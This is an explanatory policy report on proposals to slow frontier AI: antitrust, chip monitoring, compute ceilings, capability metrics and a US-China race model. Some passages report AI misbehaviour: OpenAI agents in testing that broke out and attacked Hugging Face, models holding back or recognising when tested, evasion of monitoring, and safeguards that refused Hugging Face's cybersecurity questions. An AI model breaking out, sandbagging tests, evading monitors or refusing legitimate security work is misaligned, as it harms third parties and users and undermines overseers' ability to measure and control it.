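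If rival laboratories agreed to develop AI more slowly, a court could treat this as a restriction of output, and a good motive would probably not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

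Companies can do a lot without an agreement to slow down. Each may pause on its own, and several may fund safety research together while setting their own timetables. Under a 2014 federal policy statement, they may also generally share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver to talk to them. If the three agreed not to start training their next models before March, they would face much more legal risk.

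"Waiver" can refer to several measures, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes.

| Measure | Who issues it | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | FTC or Department of Justice | Companies learn what the agencies are unlikely to challenge |
| Business review letter | Department of Justice | Companies learn how the department views one specific plan |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Agreements that the statute covers become lawful |

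Guidance and letters from the agencies would not stop private antitrust lawsuits. A business customer could claim that the slowdown had kept better models off the market and, if it won, recover three times its damages. Courts might find the agencies' view persuasive, but they would not have to follow it.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson and Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, both oppose special treatment for AI companies. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance.

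These objections apply most strongly to a slowdown that companies arrange among themselves, because the companies would choose the speed. If Congress imposed the same limit on every developer, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to agree on anything with each other.

### Official discretion and the monitoring of chips

A government that can ration AI can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, soon after it forced Anthropic to suspend two models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing regime without publishing its rules, and that this is dangerous given Trump's record of retaliation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,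 also criticised the restrictions, but his reason was that he thought they would make America lose its lead.

Other critics worry more about surveillance. Plan A would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre, which several of them compared to a global panopticon. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone who resold chips would need permission. Scott Alexander replied in July 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Doctors have to put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the system. He estimates that chipmaking, now about as regulated as the average American industry, would be among the most regulated 5%.

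Alexander adds that almost nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. To train one frontier model on such devices, someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's supply, which even the Chinese government could not do secretly. He also notes that hardly anyone called it dystopian when the Trump administration introduced several intrusive chip rules in January 2026, as part of a policy on sales to China. Those rules require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and to send chips to outside laboratories for testing.

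The comparison with medicines fits Plan A's inspections better than it fits the plan's software for shutting down chips, which would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time. No drug inspector can close every pharmacy at once, and in an economy that depended on AI, a government with this power could threaten far more than the companies it regulates.

Alexander's defence also applies only to Plan A. The charge of surveillance is much stronger against the MIRI draft, which would cover even small clusters and have governments watch researchers as well as chips. The charge would become stronger against other plans if better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, so that inspectors had to look for ever smaller clusters.

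Power could also become concentrated without central limits. If one company won the AI race, it might take over much of the economy, or its government might take over the company. Plan A is meant to prevent this. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

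### Open-weight developers

Alexander accepts that Plan A would reduce freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models from 2030. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. Start-ups build on these models to avoid the cost of training from scratch. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two American examples, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Sacks was objecting to proposals to label such models as stolen technology, but a ban on new ones would harm the same companies.

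Even a law that only required an authority to be able to withdraw any frontier model would make it illegal to release one with open weights. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Opponents can also cite the Hugging Face attack. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. Alexander replies that even without central limits, companies may stop giving models away once training costs $10 billion. Under Plan A, developers would have to publish their methods instead, so that anyone with as much compute could build a similar model. Publication would help a rival in another country, but not a university or a start-up with a few hundred chips.

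### Delayed benefits and the case for resilience

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. Suppose a two-year slowdown postpones treatments that would save a million lives a year, so two million people die who would otherwise have lived. If the slowdown also reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.025 percentage points, it would save the same number of lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive now.

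The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, one that may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled whether it would. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

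Astronomers had time to wait for better measurements because the possible impact was seven years away. People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two do not think they have that much time. A government that declines to act is also relying on a guess about the risk, even if it never states one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), uses computer security as its main example. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and fixed it faster, and governments did not ration computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers because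 defenders had better access to their own systems. Governments could guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

They think restricting supply would achieve much less. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction delays access by months unless governments also ban open models and control who may use the others. Defences that depend on restriction could also fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. They point to the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

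Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience has been neglected because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. The need for so many bodies to act is also a weakness of their proposal. If governments are too slow to protect hospitals and power grids, restricting access to gain a few months may be worthwhile, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might help in the short run.

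Resilience is also a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to notice a badly behaved system in minor tasks, long before they trust it with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since it did little economic damage and OpenAI slowed down afterwards. But the agents were still in testing when they broke out, so they harmed another company before anyone had decided to trust them. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that some of its recommendations, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy.

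### The Trump administration's reasons

Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also called the companies' fears a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. If he is right about the danger, a limit has drawbacks and no benefit. But if the danger is real, the race with China is a reason to seek a limit that binds both countries, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

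Sacks does not dismiss the danger entirely. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and therefore needed neither a regulator nor an antitrust exemption. He also argued that they would have to pay for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers prefer reliable models. But he suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, and such an agreement between competitors could break the Sherman Act.

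Sinha's column in The New Indian Express gives a good reply to the argument about customers and liability. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not its customer, so customers' preference for reliable models would not have prevented the harm. Courts can make a company pay only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

The administration's objections are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks accused the same leaders of seeking rules to protect them from competition. The administration also does not oppose every restriction. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order and a national security memorandum from June as signs of a more cautious approach.

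### Which limits the objections leave open

Trump's view that the danger is a hoax rules out every safety limit. Someone who expects any restriction to fail within months has nearly as strong a reason to reject them all, unless even a few months of restriction would be valuable.

The other objections leave room for some limits. People persuaded by Hayek should oppose letting officials decide which projects deserve compute, but they could accept a ceiling with tradable permits. Those who fear regulatory capture could accept a rule that exempts small developers and requires permits to be auctioned. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose open-ended powers over what people may build and publish. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, see some value in testing models before release, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect.

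People who fear abuse of power could support a numerical limit set by law that applied equally to every company and expired unless Congress renewed it. Such a limit would leave officials little discretion, but it would adapt slowly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, as MIRI's team assumed, then after five years a fixed ceiling would allow models whose abilities would have required about 240 times as much compute at the start. Congress could write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the rate in advance. An agency could correct a wrong guess much faster, but only with the discretion these opponents want to avoid.

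## Whether compute is the right thing to limit

A cap on operations or chips restrains AI only while compute remains a fair guide to what a model can do. Better methods make it a less reliable guide every year, and developers can also make a model more capable without using more of whatever the authority counts. How long a cap stays effective depends on how quickly this happens.

### Why compute predicts ability

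As long as developers keep the same methods and data, a larger training run reliably produces a better model. The scaling laws mentioned earlier have roughly this form:

L = E + k / C^a

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the number of training operations. E is the unpredictability that no model could remove, and k and a are constants. Developers can estimate these constants by training a few small, cheap models, then use the curve to forecast the loss of a much larger run before paying for it.

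Loss means little to a regulator, but models have generally gained abilities as it fell. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed this pattern would continue. MIRI adds that inspectors can check a count of operations against the chips, but can't check a claim about ability that way.

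The constants hold only for one generation of methods. Researchers call it algorithmic progress when a new method reaches the same loss with fewer operations. If the new method needs a third as many, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How long a ceiling lasts

Suppose the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year. An ability that needs C operations today will fit under a ceiling of K operations after t years, where

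t = log(C / K) / log(g)

If a dangerous ability needs 10^26 FLOP now and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. Soon afterwards, a developer could build a system with that ability without breaking MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a developer could do so after two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^24 | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^22 |
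|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised. An authority could keep lowering its thresholds, but enforcement would get harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor declared data centres and track new chips. The search for hidden facilities would fail first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings.

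The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. MIRI used it but thought newer data pointed to a much faster fall. Other estimates depend on what researchers measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. An authority that restricted new designs but ignored data would have missed the larger of the two gains.

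The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, suggests a faster rate. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have made training 33 times faster since May 2024, or roughly five to six times faster each year. Part of that gain comes from using the chips better, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations. Both measurements also come from tiny models. Patel and Han's largest took 10^19 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI ceiling.

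Evidence from the frontier is scarcer, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Each therefore used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025. Such models would fall below the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York, and below the 10^27 thresholds of two of the four proposed bans described earlier. The growth trend that put the largest runs of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP is a poor guide to how much compute the most capable models need.

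### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress and therefore last longer. If the cap halved the pace, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, the 10^24 ceiling in the example would hold for more than eight years instead of four.

In the MIRI study *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had taken. He started from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and three of their predecessors, because the developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models had used in pretraining (the initial training on text). For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

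The transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 inventions took negligible compute. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors needed only short tests. One of those tests, though, used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many innovations used little enough compute to be allowed under various caps. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

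MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have excluded none of the 36 innovations on his list. The most compute-intensive, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and two thirds of the 36 took less than 10^22 in total. This helps explain why the MIRI draft restricts research directly.

The compute used per innovation has grown over time, which the average doesn't show. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, which took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, Barnett found that compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, although they would still be 10 to 100 times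 lower than what frontier training used in 2025.

Papers seldom report failed experiments, and this omission probably makes caps look weaker than they would be. Two leading NanoGPT contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments suggests the same pattern at a much larger scale. Barnett also leaves out later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in bigger models. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute. Under a real cap, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

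Counting innovations doesn't show how much progress a cap would prevent. The count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, so losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress. The study also omits post-training and methods that companies keep secret.

### What developers gain after the initial training

Post-training has become a large source of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data that separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

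| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well. The large differences in their scores came mostly from reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller gain of the same kind, from 130 to 140. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which developers train this way to work through problems in steps, improve two to three times as fast as other models.

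A ceiling that counts post-training, as California's threshold does, still covers those operations, but it cannot measure how much more ability they add. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance.

Longer inference makes a model more capable, but a count of its training compute doesn't include this gain. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, described earlier, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If they had about a third as many parameters, which is typical for that difference in training, each token took about a third of the compute, so each answer took four or five times as much. That would be expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but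 cheap for someone with a single important problem, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

A developer can also make its model more capable through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The new model's compute count includes this training but none of the compute that went into the stronger model. Developers could distill the existing models that the MIRI draft exempts into new models trained below the ceiling.

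ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Distillation explains only part of the difference. Followers also copy proven methods, buy the same training tasks for less, and sometimes steal secrets. This borrowing means that a cap on the compute in each training run does less to limit capability. But a limit on the leaders would also slow their followers, who would have less to copy.

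### The acceleration of 2026

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of their training. He measures loss as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%).

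A recent model at about 0.76 (47%) began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 (around 50%), but does not know what they will be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the earlier pace, but would take less than five months at the later one.

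The forum writer gw thinks the jump may reflect two years of delayed work arriving at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about that long, and its president described the model of March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Pachocki also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part of it to automation. If they are right, the pace may slow once OpenAI has caught up, though Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027.

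Loss can fall because a company uses more compute or because it finds better methods, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute went into each model. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that the compute needed for a given ability is falling seven times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. These are costs of running models, and they fall partly because chips and software improve. A developer can also cut them by using more training compute, because training a model with half as many parameters on much more text halves the cost of each answer. The 13-fold figure does not belong in the formula for the life of a ceiling, where it would give less than two years,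 because it measures the price of answers rather than the compute needed for training. The price matters more for limits on inference, since cheaper answers let people run more agents on the same budget.

### Other things an authority could measure

Whatever unit a limit is measured in, those under it have a reason to get more out of each unit, as whalers did when quotas counted two fin whales as one blue whale. Limits on something other than compute have different gaps.

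| Measure | What it misses | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Better methods, longer inference, distillation | Build on an existing model |
| Perplexity | Post-training and longer inference | Make the score look worse |
| Tested capability | Abilities that nobody has tested | Hold the model back during the test |
| Research automation | Dangers that do not come from AI research | Credit the AI's work to staff |
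| Company spending | Cheap or stolen models | Move costs to a partner |

A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on operations. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, better methods would get them there sooner but no further. Developers can also follow the loss during training and stop the run when it reaches the limit.

Comparing companies is harder, because tokens are longer in some systems than in others. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well. One splits it into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, and the other splits it into 200 and scores 1.0. Both total 200, but only the first model would look close to a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens removes this problem. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. This score is comparable to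 OpenAI's because Microsoft splits text in the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's data, which other companies may not get.

Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises two further objections. A company could easily adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) repeats Kaplan's warning that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

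OpenAI concedes that perplexity misses gains made outside pretraining and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". As models approach the lowest possible loss, small improvements in the score would bring larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains between one limit and the next. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

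Tests of the finished model include the effects of better data, post-training and distillation, but they come after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. There are also too few difficult tasks left to test the best models accurately. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Regulators could not have used that estimate to tell whether the model exceeded a 24-hour limit. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that such tests greatly overstate what models can do in real research, where tasks are messier. OpenAI expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, so even an honest company might get a misleading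 result.

The speed of AI research is closest to what Amodei and Pachocki fear, and the hardest to measure. METR (2026) collected estimates from early in the year. One report put the gain in staff productivity at about twofold, and another put it at fourfold. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, but that does not mean eight times the progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks before METR's investigation put it at about two. The writer nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI did not cause most of the speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's later doubling may also have come from reasoning models. If so, a limit on automation would have targeted the wrong cause.

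METR has also proposed a more exact measure called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model faster, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models had horizons between zero and $3,300, and the best two made training 1 to 1.5% faster. These models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, and the contest is one narrow task, but an outside evaluator could repeat the test without relying on a company's account of its own productivity.

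Spending is easier to audit than any of these, and it covers failed experiments as well as the final run. But a spending threshold would miss a small developer with good methods. At late-2025 prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars, a thousandth of the research budget at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin. A threshold can identify the companies most likely to reach a dangerous ability first, but it cannot stop others from reaching it a few years later, when doing so costs much less.

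## Whether rival states would accept a limit and could check it

A worldwide limit has to bind rival states. The United States and China matter most, since they have received more than 80% of the world's AI compute since 2022. Opponents of a pause often argue that neither would accept one, because if either stopped alone, it would fall behind the other. By this reasoning, each would keep going even if both feared the outcome.

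*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this argument holds. Most of its seven authors are at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In the model, two countries each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their choices depend on four quantities:

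- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. It can be greater than 1, and both countries suffer it, whoever is to blame.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overcome a head start.

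In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Pausing does not mean giving up on superintelligence, because one of the two countries still builds it in the end.

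If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the probability that it would lose if both countries made the same choice. The leader's q is below 50% and falls as Δ grows, while the laggard's rises.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries with σ at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. A country that raced while its rival paused would raise its chance to 82%, but would create a 12% risk of catastrophe (15% of 82%). Racing is not worth that risk if losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

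A country that expects its rival to race has much more to lose by pausing, since its chance of winning would drop from 50% to 18%. It would pause only if C were above 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries could either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

The table shows which values of C lead to each of the model's four outcomes, for an even race and for one in which the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

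| Outcome | Even race | Leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 1.6 | below 1.0 |
| Trust: both pause, but only if each expects the other to | 1.6–8.9 | never |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | never | 1.0–3.7 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

Inspections would help most in the Trust range, where each country wants to pause if the other does. They would achieve little by themselves in the Preemption range, because a country would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped. An agreement there would also need penalties for racing or rewards for stopping.

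A pause is easier when luck matters more. If σ doubles to 0.2, two equal countries can both pause once C reaches about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two countries always succeeds, so the result is about how unpredictable the winner is.

In practice, a pause depends on how costly governments believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be very costly is spreading, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that several countries then set up. Their evidence is weaker for governments than for researchers and voters. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order, but Trump revoked it and has called fear of AI a hoax. The model also assumes that both countries see the same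 danger. If Washington thought C was 5 and Beijing thought it was 0.5, no pause would be stable in an even race.

### Whether a bigger American lead would help

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China, but also to stay well ahead of it. The Indian Express summarises the agreements he has in mind, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons
2. tests of powerful models before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks
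3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
4. a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify

In the meantime he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and try to stop model theft and unauthorised distillation. He argues that if the American lead grows over the next three to five years, both sides will have more room to negotiate. He writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

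The race model supports only part of this. A large lead does make it easier for America to slow down. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause on its own once C reached 1.0, whereas one of two equal rivals would do so only once C reached 8.9. But a large American lead also makes China less willing to join in. An equal rival would match an American pause once C reached 1.6, whereas a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would do so only at 3.7, because a country that expects to lose anyway gives up little by gambling.

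This matters less if America has an overwhelming lead. If China had only a 1% chance, racing while America paused would raise it to about 4%, and America could largely ignore the attempt. Amodei's strategy is therefore more convincing as a way to slow down without a treaty than as a way to get one.

Aditya Sinha makes a related criticism in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express. He describes Amodei's essay as a plan for the Subversion case, since the essay assumes the laggard will keep racing and tries to hold it back with export controls. In the model, the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Sinha notes that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing, although sharing that data might change Chinese views of the danger.

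The formula suggests that China could also be persuaded if the loser kept more of the value of winning. If the loser kept 60% (a W of 0.4), a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would match an American pause once C reached 0.9, rather than 3.7. Plan A's promise of a growing Chinese share of compute would have this kind of effect. As Sinha points out, Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything has the opposite effect, because it puts W at its maximum.

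Chinese state media saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, which called the plan a coordinated response to Chinese competition and said a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". According to Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. In July Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control, but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

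China's standards and internet regulators have said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. Beijing therefore seems to object more to who would set the limits than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new official dialogue, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) recounts.

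At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also ruled out a slowdown, saying America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That probably made it easier to reach, since neither country has to give up any AI capability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement,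 so it may not be firm.

Trump's position on wider rules is less clear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. But VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". A modest agreement on testing might be compatible with both statements, but an international body that could veto American training runs would not be.

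Experts close to the official talks have also proposed modest steps. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University belong to a US-China dialogue on AI and security that has met since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the recommendations they published in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

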